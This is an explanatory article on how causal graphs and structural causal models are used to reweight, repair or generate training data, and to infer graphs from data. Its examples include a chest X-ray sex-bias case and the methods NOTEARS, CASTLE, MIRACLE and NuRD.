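# Using causal graphs to remove bias from data and to generate data outside the training distribution

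## Causal graphs, spurious correlations and three ways to change a data set

Machine-learning models learn the correlations in their training data, including some that will not hold where people use the model. Some remedies use a causal graph, a diagram of variables in which arrows run from cause to effect and never form a loop (also called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG). Researchers draw the graph from knowledge of the subject or infer it from data. They then use it to change the training set by giving some examples more weight, correcting others, or generating new ones. They hope that a predictor trained on the changed data, called the downstream model, will make fewer mistakes on cases that the original data represent badly.

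Take an invented hospital with 1,000 chest X-rays that wants a classifier for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 450 | 50 |
| Women | 50 | 450 |

A classifier that ignores the lungs and labels every man "healthy" and every woman "ill" gets 900 of the 1,000 patients right. At a hospital with 250 patients in each of the four groups, it gets 500 right, which is no better than chance. At a hospital with the opposite skew, its accuracy is 10%.

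Sex is easy to identify from an X-ray. In *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex*, a network did so with an AUC above 0.99, using 66,643 X-rays of healthy adults. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) Networks that learn from skewed X-rays use this information, though less crudely than the rule above. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) subsampled a large X-ray collection so that effusion was correlated with sex, then trained an ordinary network on the result. Its accuracy was 85.4% on new X-rays with the same skew, 71.5% on balanced ones and 57.4% on those with the opposite skew. Accuracy would have fallen much further if the network had detected only sex, so it was evidently using evidence from the lungs as well.

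On the training data, the right strategy is to mix the evidence from sex and lungs. In the table, the odds of illness before looking at the lungs are 9 to 1 for a woman and 1 to 9 for a man. Suppose the lungs in one picture multiply the odds of illness by 4. The odds become 36 to 1 for a woman and 4 to 9 for a man, so the best guess for the man is "healthy". At the balanced hospital, the same lungs give odds of 4 to 1 for either sex, so the best guess is "ill". Training that minimises errors on the skewed table therefore pushes a network towards the wrong answer for that man at the balanced hospital.

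How much a network relies on a spurious correlation depends on how hard the true features are to learn. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) built artificial data sets whose difficulty they could adjust. When a straight line separated the classes, standard training stayed robust until about 99% of the examples carried the misleading correlation. When the true boundary was complicated, networks relied on the easier feature, small networks more than large ones. When the classes overlapped, so that no boundary could be perfect, larger networks did worse than small ones.

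A spurious correlation is an association in the training data that is not due to the relation of interest and may change or vanish in use. In the table, the association comes entirely from how the hospital compiled its records, but real associations are seldom entirely spurious. In peripheral artery disease, the example in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, sex may really affect the risk, and a data set can exaggerate a real link. Removing the link completely would then also discard some true information.

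### Two equations, worked through

A structural causal model adds equations to the graph. Each variable gets one equation, which computes its value from its direct causes (its parents in the graph) and a noise term for everything the model leaves out. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give an example small enough to work by hand:

$$X := U_X, \qquad Y := 3X + U_Y$$

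The noise terms $U_X$ and $U_Y$ are independent, and each follows $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so we can't rearrange the equation. The graph has one arrow, from X to Y.

With independent noise terms, the joint distribution of any such model splits into one factor per variable:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_{i} P(X_i \mid \text{parents of } X_i)$$

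Here that means $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, where X follows $N(0,1)$ and Y given X follows $N(3X, 1)$. Each factor is a mechanism, the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. Drawing X and then drawing Y given X generates a data point.

Probability theory alone also permits the reverse split, $P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$, where Y follows $N(0,10)$ and X given Y follows $N(0.3Y,\ 0.1)$. Any set of (X, Y) pairs fits both versions equally well, so inferring a graph from data requires further assumptions.

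An intervention sets a variable from outside, which removes the influence of its usual causes. In the model, it replaces the variable's equation with a constant. Under do(X = 1), the first equation becomes X := 1, and Y follows $N(3,1)$. Selecting the data points with X = 1 gives the same distribution for Y. But intervening on the effect, Y, gives a different result from selecting data points by their value of Y. Under do(Y = 6.5), X keeps its old distribution with mean 0, because Y does not cause X. Among data points with Y = 6.5, X averages 1.95. A statistical model learned from the pairs captures this average but not the result of the intervention.

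A counterfactual describes what a particular data point would have been if one variable had been different and the point's noise terms had stayed the same. For example, if the observed point is X = 2, Y = 6.5, we can ask what Y would have been if X had been 1. Calculating the answer takes three steps.

1. Abduction recovers the noise from the observation. Since 6.5 = 3 × 2 + U_Y, the noise term is 0.5.
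2. Action replaces the equation for X with X := 1.
3. Prediction runs the altered model with the recovered noise, and gives Y = 3 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5.

The intervention gave a distribution around 3, while the counterfactual gives a single number, because the observation has already fixed the noise. No data can check that number directly. As Schölkopf and von Kügelgen point out, nobody ever observes the same case under both conditions, and some critics therefore regard counterfactuals as unscientific.

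The same steps work on images, where the noise stands for whatever makes an X-ray specific to one patient. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, use them to test classifiers. They recover the noise from a real X-ray, then generate 16 images of the "same" patient, each with a different combination of sex and age. When they deliberately biased a classifier towards classifying women as ill, its ordinary test loss hardly changed (0.444 before, 0.443 after), but the loss of its prediction averaged over the 16 images rose from 0.501 to 0.629. They acknowledge that any error in the generator's causal assumptions also affects the test.

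Much of the medical-imaging literature uses "counterfactual" more loosely. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) distinguishes causal counterfactuals, which come from the three steps above, from image counterfactuals, which are any edits that change an attribute and keep the image's identity, whether or not a causal model guided them.

### The assumption that mechanisms change one at a time

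These methods assume that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. If every mechanism changed with the setting, the methods would be of little use for new data. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) calls this the principle of independent causal mechanisms and traces it back to the economists Trygve Haavelmo and Herbert Simon. Its example compares weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different altitudes, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs. But the physics by which altitude lowers temperature is nearly the same, so a model of temperature given altitude from one country should also work in the other, while a model of altitude given temperature should not.

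If the mean of X in the two equations moves from 0 to 2 and nothing else changes, then only $P(X)$ changes in the causal split, and Y given X is still $N(3X,1)$. In the reverse split both factors change, so a model fitted that way would have to relearn both. Y moves from $N(0,10)$ to $N(6,10)$, and X given Y moves from $N(0.3Y,\ 0.1)$ to $N(0.3Y + 0.2,\ 0.1)$.

Schölkopf and colleagues also hypothesize that small changes in a distribution usually, but not always, affect only a few of the causal factors, which they call the sparse mechanism shift. The X-ray example assumes that sex and illness affect the image in the same way at both hospitals, and that only the mix of patients differs. If the second hospital also has a different scanner, the mechanism that produces the images has changed too, and rebalancing men and women won't correct for that.

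### Reweighting, repairing and generating

Many of the methods that use these ideas are called unsupervised learning, which means modelling the distribution of the data without a target to predict, but they often use labels. In *De-Biasing Generative Models using Counterfactual Methods*, Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2022) build on a standard unsupervised generator but train its causal part on labels that record what each image contains. Without labels of some kind, such as a record of the patients' sex, it is hard to state which correlation should be removed.

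Reweighting changes how much each data point counts in training without changing the data point itself. In the X-ray table, each of the 50 ill men would count nine times as much as each of the 450 healthy men, and the women would be reweighted likewise. The method needs no equations, but someone has to use the graph to decide which variables to balance, and they can choose wrongly. In the graph that Ibrahim and colleagues draw in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, effusion reduces lung volume because the fluid compresses the lung. Lung volume correlates with illness just as sex does in the table, but balancing it would remove a real sign of the disease. We can decide to balance sex by common sense, without a graph. When Fay and colleagues resampled the under-represented groups, accuracy on the oppositely skewed pictures rose from 57.4% to 69.4%.

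Reweighting also needs overlap, meaning that every relevant combination of values occurs in the data with some probability. If the files contain no ill men, reweighting cannot increase their share.

Repairing means replacing wrong values or filling in missing ones, and it requires the mechanisms that involve the damaged variable. In the two-equation model, if a record has X = 2 and no Y, we draw Y from $N(6,1)$. If a record has Y = 6.5 and no X, we run the mechanism backwards and draw X from $N(1.95,\ 0.1)$. Counterfactuals can also be treated as missing values, because each patient's record holds the outcome of the treatment given and a blank for the treatment not given. Repair becomes circular when it relies on the biased data. If a program fills in a woman's missing diagnosis from the frequencies in the X-ray table, it will write "ill" nine times out of ten, and the repaired table will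 keep the old skew and make it look better supported.

Generating new data is the most demanding option and requires a generative model, usually one of three types. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each data point into a short list of random-looking numbers and to rebuild the point from them, so that new random numbers yield new points. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce fake data and a second to distinguish it from real data, until the second network can no longer tell them apart. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted data, and generates new data by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. None of these models contains a causal graph by default, so any of them that faithfully learned the X-ray table would generate 45% healthy men and 45% ill women.

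*DECAF* (2021), a GAN-based system for tables, trains a separate generator for each column and runs them in the order given by a causal graph, parents before children. This requires the full graph and a learned mechanism for every variable in the new data. The design also allows edge removal, which means deleting an arrow from the trained generator so that new samples no longer carry that influence. The child's generator still needs an input for the disconnected parent, so *DECAF* supplies either an independent draw or a fixed value.

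In the two-equation model, we can remove the edge from X to Y by using a second, independent draw X′ as the stand-in for X and computing Y := 3X′ + U_Y. Y still follows $N(0,10)$, but its correlation with X drops from about 0.95 to zero. Fixing the stand-in at 0 also removes the correlation, but it narrows the distribution of Y to $N(0,1)$, so the choice of stand-in matters. Removing an edge changes the model less than an intervention on Y, which would set Y to a constant. Bhat and colleagues stress this difference, because a variable still responds to its remaining parents after they delete one edge into it.

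### Four meanings of "outside the training distribution"

Papers on these methods often claim to provide out-of-distribution (OOD) data or OOD generalisation. The term "OOD" covers any difference between the training distribution and the one in use. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the term does not specify which mechanism changed. It can refer to at least four quite different things.

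The mildest change alters only how often known combinations occur. The balanced hospital has the same four groups as the skewed one, but in different proportions. The support (the set of points that a distribution can produce with non-zero probability) is unchanged, so reweighting is enough in principle.

If we delete the 50 ill men from the training files, the model has to handle a new combination of known values, because the files still include men and ill people but no ill men. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) defines this case exactly. Each picture x has a list of attributes z, and the mechanism $p(x \mid z)$ is the same in training and in use. Some lists z in use never occur in training, but each of their entries does. The paper's running example is a bird data set. The training data contain waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds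 on water, and the test adds waterbirds on land.

Reweighting the data cannot supply the missing group, but a generator might. *Structural Extrapolated Data Generation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a peacock eating ice cream, where the training set has pictures of peacocks and of ice-cream eaters but none that combine the two. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) reports that conditional diffusion models with standard training have difficulty combining attributes when the target lies outside the distributions they learned from. It suggests causal generative models as a possible solution but does not test them. Predictors have a related problem, because a new combination of factors can produce a picture unlike any the network has learned to encode, even if each factor stays within its familiar range (*AnyGoal*, 2026).

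Values beyond the observed range are harder still. Suppose the training data for the two equations cover X from −3 to 3 and the question is about X = 10. Anyone who knows that the equation is linear answers "about 30". A flexible network fitted to the same points won't necessarily continue the line, and the arrow from X to Y does not specify the shape of the curve. *Timesynth* (2026), a framework for synthetic health signals, tests this kind of extrapolation with signal frequencies from two bands below the training range and two above it, while keeping the other settings within their training ranges. Scaling up does not seem to solve the problem. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites evaluations in which scaled-up video diffusion models still failed to extrapolate basic mechanics and instead imitated the nearest training example. Zhang and colleagues treat generation as impossible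 for an attribute value that never appears in the data in any form, because the data contain no information about what it looks like.

Lastly, a generated point can violate the real mechanism. In one experiment by Bhat and colleagues, the sun moves but the pendulum's shadow stays where it was, which puts the image, in their words, "outside of the ground-truth physics". The independent draw in the two-equation example also readily produces points that violate the mechanism, such as X = 2, Y = −3. Each value is ordinary by itself, but under the true equation this Y is nine standard deviations from its expected value given X.

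An ill man and a shadow in the wrong place can both have a count of zero in the training data, even though only the ill man is possible in reality. Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge of the mechanism that produces the data. Sometimes the user wants to break a mechanism on purpose. *DECAF* gives the example of an arrow from gender to job opportunity. This influence may well have shaped the original records, but the user wants the new data to be free of it.

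## How a causal graph is inferred, and how it is used to fill in missing values

Common sense was enough to pick sex as the variable to balance in the X-ray table, but in a table of 11 proteins or 200 symptoms, nobody may know which variables affect which. Researchers then try to infer the graph from the data. They can't try every graph, because the number of possible acyclic graphs grows from 25 for three variables to about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten.

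### Independence tests, scores and continuous optimisation

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses tests of independence to infer a graph. It starts with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes a line if the two variables are independent, either in the whole data set or among records that agree on some other variables. Then it gives a direction to as many of the remaining lines as it can. Suppose rain and a sprinkler on a timer both wet a pavement. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, so PC deletes the line between them. But they are dependent among days when the pavement is wet, because if it didn't rain, the sprinkler must have run. The two remaining lines can produce this pattern only if both arrows point to the pavement.

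Fast greedy equivalence search (FGES) gives each graph a score that rewards fit to the data and penalises extra arrows. It adds arrows one at a time until the score stops improving, then removes arrows for as long as doing so improves the score. Both methods assume that no unrecorded variable influences two of the recorded ones.

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, turned the search into a smooth optimisation problem, which their method, NOTEARS, solves with standard numerical tools. A matrix G holds the strength of every possible arrow, with zero for no arrow. For a table X with N rows, NOTEARS adjusts all the entries of G together to minimise

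$$\frac{1}{2N}\lVert X - XG\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j}|G_{ij}|$$

The squared term is the error from predicting each variable from its parents, and λ sets the price of strong arrows. With no other condition, the optimiser would happily use X to predict Y and Y to predict X. NOTEARS therefore needs a condition that rules out loops and is smooth enough for an optimiser to follow its slope. Zheng and colleagues used a matrix exponential. *DAG-GNN* (2019) gives a polynomial version that is easier to program, and its simplest form for n variables is

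$$\operatorname{tr}\left[(I + G\circ G)^n\right] - n = 0$$

Here I is the identity matrix, G∘G squares every entry of G, so that positive and negative strengths can't cancel, and tr adds up the diagonal. Multiplying the matrix by itself traces routes through the graph, and a diagonal entry exceeds 1 only if some route returns to its starting point. With two variables, an arrow of strength a one way and b the other way, this gives

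$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0&a\\b&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (I+G\circ G)^2=\begin{pmatrix}1+a^2b^2&2a^2\\2b^2&1+a^2b^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal adds up to 2 + 2a²b², so the condition becomes 2a²b² = 0, which requires removing one of the arrows. The penalty tends to eliminate the weaker arrow because its slope is steeper with respect to that arrow's weight. At a = 2 and b = 0.5, the slope is 2 with respect to a and 8 with respect to b, so the penalty shrinks b four times as fast. Researchers have since proposed other constraints with computational or numerical advantages, as *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025) notes.

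NOTEARS enforces the condition over several rounds, usually fewer than ten, then deletes arrows whose strength is below a threshold. It can stop at a solution that is only locally best. On simulated data, it did much better than a fast greedy search when the graphs had many arrows, but the greedy search was very competitive on sparse graphs.

Both methods had more trouble with real data. Zheng and colleagues tried them on 7,466 measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells, for which biologists accept a network of 20 arrows. The usual measure of error is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of arrows one must add, delete or reverse to turn the inferred graph into the accepted one. Both methods scored 22, which is worse than the 20 that a graph with no arrows would score.

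### Opposite arrows that fit equally well

The direction of some arrows, like the one in the two-equation model, would remain undecided even with unlimited data. For example, if A and C are correlated but become independent once B is fixed, the graph could be A → B → C, A ← B ← C or A ← B → C. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. When the mechanisms are linear and the noise is Gaussian with unknown variances, observational data can identify only the class. PC and FGES return this class as a graph with some lines left undirected.

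NOTEARS returns a single graph anyway. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, traced its choice of direction to the scale of the variables. In the two-equation model, the true arrow, X → Y, leaves a squared error of 1 for X, which has no parent, and 1 for Y, a total of 2. The reverse arrow leaves 10 for Y and 0.1 for X, a total of 10.1. If X is a length in metres and we convert it to feet, its variance rises from 1 to 10.8. The true arrow then leaves a total error of 11.8 and the reverse arrow 11.1, so the reverse arrow now has the lower error. If we instead rescale both variables to variance 1, both directions have a total error of 1.1.

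The true arrow scored better in metres only because the effect varied more than the cause. Simulated benchmarks usually have this pattern, because each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds its own noise. In the simulations of Reisach and colleagues, variance increased along more than 94% of the directed paths on average. They wrote a deliberately naive method that sorts the variables by variance and then regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS on the raw data, but NOTEARS did far worse after they rescaled every variable to variance 1. On the protein data, variance increased along only 57% of the paths, compared with 50% expected by chance. Rescaling doesn't fully fix a benchmark, because the correlations between neighbours in a simulated chain tend to grow along the causal order, and a program can exploit that too.

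There are better reasons to prefer one direction, but each needs an assumption or extra data. One applies when the noise is non-Gaussian. Let X be uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y be X plus independent noise with the same distribution. The spread of Y is the same at every value of X. But the spread of X depends on Y: X must be 1 when Y = 2, and can be anything from −1 to 1 when Y = 0, so no model of the form "X equals a multiple of Y plus independent noise" can fit the data. If Y is instead a curved function of X plus independent noise, there is generally a similar asymmetry, even if the noise is Gaussian.

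Intervening on each variable in turn can also settle the direction, and data from several environments can substitute for such an experiment. In the earlier example, moving the mean of X from 0 to 2 changed only one factor in the causal split but both factors in the reverse split. If we assume that mechanisms change one at a time, we can therefore choose X → Y.

Most of these methods also assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are never independent just because two effects cancel exactly. Reisach and colleagues point out that nobody can test this assumption.

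### Causal variables hidden in pixels

The columns of a table can serve as the variables of a causal graph. An image contains only pixels, so causal variables such as the size and colour of an object have to be inferred from them. Researchers have tried to do this with unlabelled images by training a network to describe each image with a few independent numbers, one per variable, an approach called disentanglement. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that disentanglement from unlabelled data is impossible without further assumptions about both the models and the data.

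A small case shows why. Suppose an object's size z₁ and colour z₂ are independent and each follows N(0,1). Define two new numbers:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

z₁′ and z₂′ are also independent, and each follows N(0,1). A generator that receives them can first undo the mixing and then draw exactly the same images. So we can't tell from the images whether the underlying factors are size and colour or two blends of them. The theorem applies to any independent factors that have a density, because we can convert each one to a normal variable, mix them and convert back. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), explains that a description that separates the factors of one generator must mix those of the other.

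In experiments consistent with the theorem, Locatello and colleagues found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without supervision. More disentanglement also did not seem to reduce the number of examples required for later tasks.

Labels can distinguish the true factors from the blends. If some images come with recorded sizes, only z₁ matches them, not z₁′. Data from a second environment can help too. Suppose that in a second set of images the variance of size is 4 and nothing else has changed. Size and colour are still independent there, but z₁′ and z₂′ now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. If we assume that the true factors are independent in both sets, we can reject the blends. Networks can also mix factors in far more complicated ways, and ruling those out takes more environments or stronger assumptions.

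### Learning a graph while learning to predict

Even an uncertain graph might make a useful training aid. Kyono, Zhang and van der Schaar (2020), in *CASTLE*, trained a network to predict a target Y and, at the same time, to predict every input from the other variables. Each variable has its own sub-network, which cannot see that variable, and the sub-networks share their hidden layers. With d inputs, the loss is

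$$\frac1N\lVert Y-\hat Y\rVert^2+\lambda\left[\frac1N\lVert \tilde X-f(\tilde X)\rVert^2+\left(\operatorname{tr}e^{M\circ M}-d-1\right)^2+\beta\lVert W\rVert_1\right]$$

Ŷ is the prediction of Y, X̃ is the table including Y, and f(X̃) contains the network's predictions for every column of that table. W holds the input-layer weights, and M records how strongly each variable feeds each sub-network. The bracketed terms penalise poor reconstruction, loops and large input weights.

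The table below shows some of the results on public data sets. The middle column shows the best result from six other methods of reducing overfitting, such as randomly switching off units or adding noise to the inputs.

| Data set and measure | Early stopping only | Best of six others | CASTLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook metrics, squared error | 0.758 | 0.372 | 0.246 |
| Boston housing, squared error | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.123 |
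| Bioconcentration, squared error | 0.359 | 0.319 | 0.318 |
| Pima diabetes, AUC | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.817 |
| Las Vegas ratings, AUC | 0.559 | 0.597 | 0.595 |

CASTLE wins most of the comparisons, but often by less than the variation between runs. The test records were a random fifth of each data set, so the gains relate to overfitting and don't measure how well CASTLE predicts on data from other sources.

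It is also doubtful that correct arrows explain CASTLE's improvements in prediction. CASTLE rescales all continuous variables to variance 1, which removes the cue that NOTEARS depended on in simulations. Its loss also permits non-causal solutions, so the network will use an effect of Y to predict Y if the effect predicts it much better than Y's causes do. Kyono and colleagues accept this because their aim is prediction. In one simulation with 500 training records, early stopping alone gave an error of 0.83, a network that reconstructed all its inputs without a graph gave 0.79, and CASTLE gave 0.77. Reconstruction without a graph therefore achieved two thirds of CASTLE's improvement over early stopping. On real data, the graph-free method was inconsistent, and on a heart-disease data set its AUC fell to 0.701, against 0.929 for CASTLE.

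### Filling in missing values from their causes

Missing values can create correlations that the complete data would not have. Suppose half of the young people and half of the old people in a survey smoke. All non-smokers answer the question about smoking, but only 40% of young smokers and 80% of old smokers do. Among those who answer, 29% of the young and 44% of the old are smokers. A program trained on these answers will fill in the missing ones as if smoking rose with age.

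Kyono, Bellot and colleagues (2021), in *MIRACLE*, try to avoid such errors by predicting each missing value from its causal parents instead of from all other columns. Graph learning needs a complete table, so MIRACLE starts with the output of an ordinary imputation method and refines it repeatedly. Its network produces a new value for each entry and estimates the probability that the entry would be recorded. The loss has three parts:

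$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_1+\beta_1\mathcal R_1+\beta_2\mathcal R_2$$

L₁ measures how well the network reproduces the recorded values and predicts which entries are missing. R₁ penalises loops, using the exponential version of the NOTEARS condition.

R₂ penalises the network when the average of its values for a column differs from an average estimated from the recorded values, which is weighted to make up for missing ones. Suppose 50 young patients have a blood pressure of 120 and 50 old patients have 140, but only half of the young patients' values are recorded. The recorded values average 133. Counting each recorded young patient's value twice makes up for the missing half and gives an average of 130. This correction is valid only when the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself.

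MIRACLE also assumes that no arrow runs from a variable to its own missingness. The smoking survey violates this assumption, since smokers withhold the answer partly because they smoke, although Kyono and colleagues use a similar example to motivate the method. They also assume that there are no hidden common causes and that variables without parents are never missing.

That last assumption points to a drawback of using parents alone. If X is missing in the two-equation model, it has no parents, so the best guess is its mean, 0, with an error variance of 1. Using its effect, Y, would reduce the error variance to 0.1. Kyono and colleagues justify using only parents by arguing that the relation between a variable and its causes should stay the same when different entries are missing.

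They applied MIRACLE to six existing imputation methods, on simulated and public data, and report that it improved the results in almost every setting and never made them worse. Kyono (2021), in *Towards Causally-Aware Machine Learning*, adds that it helped most when it identified only a few causal parents, and that imputation got worse when it identified many. That may be because the few parents it identified were the real causes, but predicting from fewer columns also reduces overfitting, whether or not those columns are causes. MIRACLE can only correct for blanks in existing records, so if a hospital has few records of ill men, it cannot add more.

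### Newer methods and their accuracy

*DAGAF* (Petkov, MacLellan and Dong, 2026) learns a graph and generates new tables. It learns the graph by minimising a loss that includes squared error, the NOTEARS-style penalty on loops and several measures of how much its output differs from the real data. It then copies the learned connections into a separate generator and trains that as a GAN.

On simulated linear data with 100 variables, DAGAF's average SHD was 38.8, compared with 102.8 for NOTEARS. Squared error is a key part of DAGAF, so the warning about variable scales applies to its simulated scores too. On the protein data it scored 8 or 9, depending on the assumed type of mechanism, while the best earlier methods in the comparison scored 15 and an empty graph scores 20. It also did best on three of four discrete benchmarks, but on the fourth, Alarm, it scored 43 and another method scored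 35. Petkov and colleagues themselves conclude that discrete data don't identify the graph. They tested the quality of the generated tables in simulations where DAGAF had recovered the graph perfectly, so these tests don't show how much a wrong graph would reduce that quality.

Language models are another source of evidence because they can use the meaning of column names. In *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, Zanna and Sano (2025) ask a language model whether one variable causes another. They choose each pair to ask about based on statistical dependence, the model's confidence and the number of earlier queries, and they reject any arrow that would close a loop. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found (1 is perfect). GES is the algorithm that FGES speeds up.

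| Graph | PC | GES | NOTEARS | Language-model-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated census data, 28 arrows | 0.382 | 0.473 | 0.039 | 0.585 |
| Child heart disease, 25 arrows | 0.255 | 0.341 | 0.356 | 0.533 |
| Nerve pain, 770 arrows | 0.078 | not completed | 0.044 | 0.136 |

In the census case, the method found about 13 of the 28 arrows, including the direct ones from sex and race to income. In the nerve-pain case, it found about 58 of 770. These scores come from the best-performing settings, so they overstate the method's typical performance. The census graph also follows published ideas about what affects income, which may well have been in the language model's training data. Language models have improved much since these experiments, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones could do.

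In *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026) instead pretrained a network, TabPFN-CFM, on tables from a wide variety of random structural causal models, so that it can estimate the graph behind a new table without further training. On 500 simulated data sets whose equations had forms absent from its training, its AUC for distinguishing real arrows from absent ones was 0.889, compared with 0.685 for PC and 0.654 for GES. The gap in accuracy was smaller (91% against 86% for PC), because most pairs of variables have no arrow and a method can score well by proposing few.

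Zhu and colleagues also measured how much a correct graph helps with prediction. In the simulations, giving the network the true graph cut its squared error in predicting the results of interventions from 0.765 to 0.739, and in predicting counterfactuals from 0.607 to 0.572. Predictions without an intervention did not improve. On a law-school data set with an established graph, the graph reduced the interventional error slightly, from 0.904 to 0.896, but raised the counterfactual error from 0.124 to 0.145. Zhu and colleagues prove that a correct graph can't make an ideal predictor less accurate, so either the network uses the graph imperfectly or the established graph is wrong.

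## Reweighting data until the spurious correlation disappears

Unlike filling in missing values, which requires a complete causal graph, reweighting requires only enough of the graph to choose which variable to balance. Researchers often call this variable the nuisance. It affects the input, and its relationship with the label may change when the model is used. In the table of 1,000 X-rays, the nuisance z is the patient's sex, the label y is effusion, and the input x is the image.

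### The weight and what it costs

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, assume that only the link between nuisance and label changes from one setting to another. The training distribution is then

$$p(x,y,z)=p(y)\,p(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid y,z)$$

and only the middle factor needs correcting. The target is $p(y)\,p(z)\,p(x\mid y,z)$, in which the nuisance no longer depends on the label. Dividing the target by the training distribution gives the weight for each data point:

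$$w=\frac{p(z)}{p(z\mid y)}=\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid z)}$$

The second form follows from Bayes' rule. Multiplying the joint distribution of y and z by w gives $\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid z)}\,p(y\mid z)\,p(z)=p(y)\,p(z)$, so y and z are independent in the weighted data. The mechanism that produces the picture cancels out, so nobody has to model it.

In the X-ray table, half of all patients are ill but only a tenth of the men are. An ill man therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a healthy man gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. For women the weights are swapped, so an ill woman gets 0.556 and a healthy woman gets 5. Each of the four cells then counts as 250 patients.

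Reweighting makes estimates noisier, because 100 of the 1,000 patients now carry half of the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. Here it is 1,000²/2,778 = 360. If each rare cell held only 5 patients and each common cell 495, each patient in a rare cell would get a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would fall to about 40. The method becomes unreliable well before the rare cells are empty, when overlap fails and the formula divides by zero.

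### Which causal graphs justify the weights

Statisticians use the same method, inverse propensity weighting, to estimate the effects of treatments. The propensity is the probability that a patient gets the treatment, given characteristics such as age. Suppose half of the patients are young and half old. After treatment, the young score 10 and the old score 20, so treating everyone would give an average of 15. But doctors treated 80% of the young and 20% of the old, so the treated patients average 12. Weighting each treated patient by 1/propensity (1.25 for the young, 5 for the old) brings the average back to 15.

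For the X-rays, the label replaces the treatment and sex replaces age. The extra p(y) in the numerator just keeps the overall share of ill patients unchanged. Both corrections are valid only under certain causal graphs.

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) tested four graphs. In the most favourable one, a hidden factor links the label and the nuisance, and each affects the picture separately. For this graph, they covered the top of pictures of handwritten digits with red or blue noise, made the colour correlate with whether the digit was small or large, and trained networks to tell small digits from large ones. On test pictures without the correlation, balancing raised accuracy from 71.7% to 88.0%, and accuracy in the worst group (a combination of label and colour) from 38.0% to 83.6%. The colour could no longer be read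 from the network's internal description of the picture.

Balancing failed when a second, unrecorded factor also correlated with the label. In the experiment, this factor was the position of an added green cross, and only the colour was balanced. Accuracy on data without the correlations was then 64.7% overall and 55.5% in the worst group.

Balancing also failed when one feature of the picture depended on both the label and the nuisance. Schrouff and colleagues made the noise one colour if the digit was large or the nuisance was "on", and another colour otherwise. The colour is a collider, a common effect of two variables, like the wet pavement that made rain and the sprinkler dependent. After balancing, digit size and nuisance are independent, but the second colour still occurs only with small digits, so a network can still use it. When the colour stopped depending on the digit, accuracy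 in the worst group was 0%.

Balancing a collider directly can create a correlation where none existed. In a hypothetical dataset, half of the patients have an effusion and half, independently, have heart disease. The chance of intensive care is 10% with neither illness, 50% with one and 90% with both. If we weight the records until effusion and intensive care are independent, heart disease appears in 40% of the patients with an effusion and 60% of those without. A classifier trained on these records would learn to treat a healthy heart as a sign of effusion.

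The case is less clear when the input causes the label, as when readers judge a review helpful because of its text. Schrouff and colleagues show that balancing can then give a stable predictor but not the best one, because weights that depend on the label also distort the relation between text and label. Their experiment on Amazon reviews, with artificial word endings as the nuisance, doesn't demonstrate this loss very well. They compare the balanced model's 57.4% with 65.8% for a model without this balancing, measured on data where the endings still helped. Where the endings were uninformative, the balanced model did better (58.3% against 55.8%).

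### Nuisance-randomised distillation

Puli and colleagues designed nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD) to handle features that mix the label y with the nuisance z. The first step makes y and z independent, and the second trains the model to ignore the mixed features that remain.

The first step has two versions. Reweighting-NuRD uses the weight derived above. Its nuisance can be as complicated as the border of a picture, so p(y | z) can't be estimated by counting examples in cells, and a network has to estimate it instead. A network that memorised the training data would give every recorded label a probability of 1. Every weight would then equal p(y), which would leave the correlation in place. To prevent this, Puli and colleagues split the data into five parts and calculate the weights for each part with a network trained on the other four. Generative-NuRD instead learns the mechanism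 p(x | y, z), draws labels and nuisances independently, and generates a new picture for each pair.

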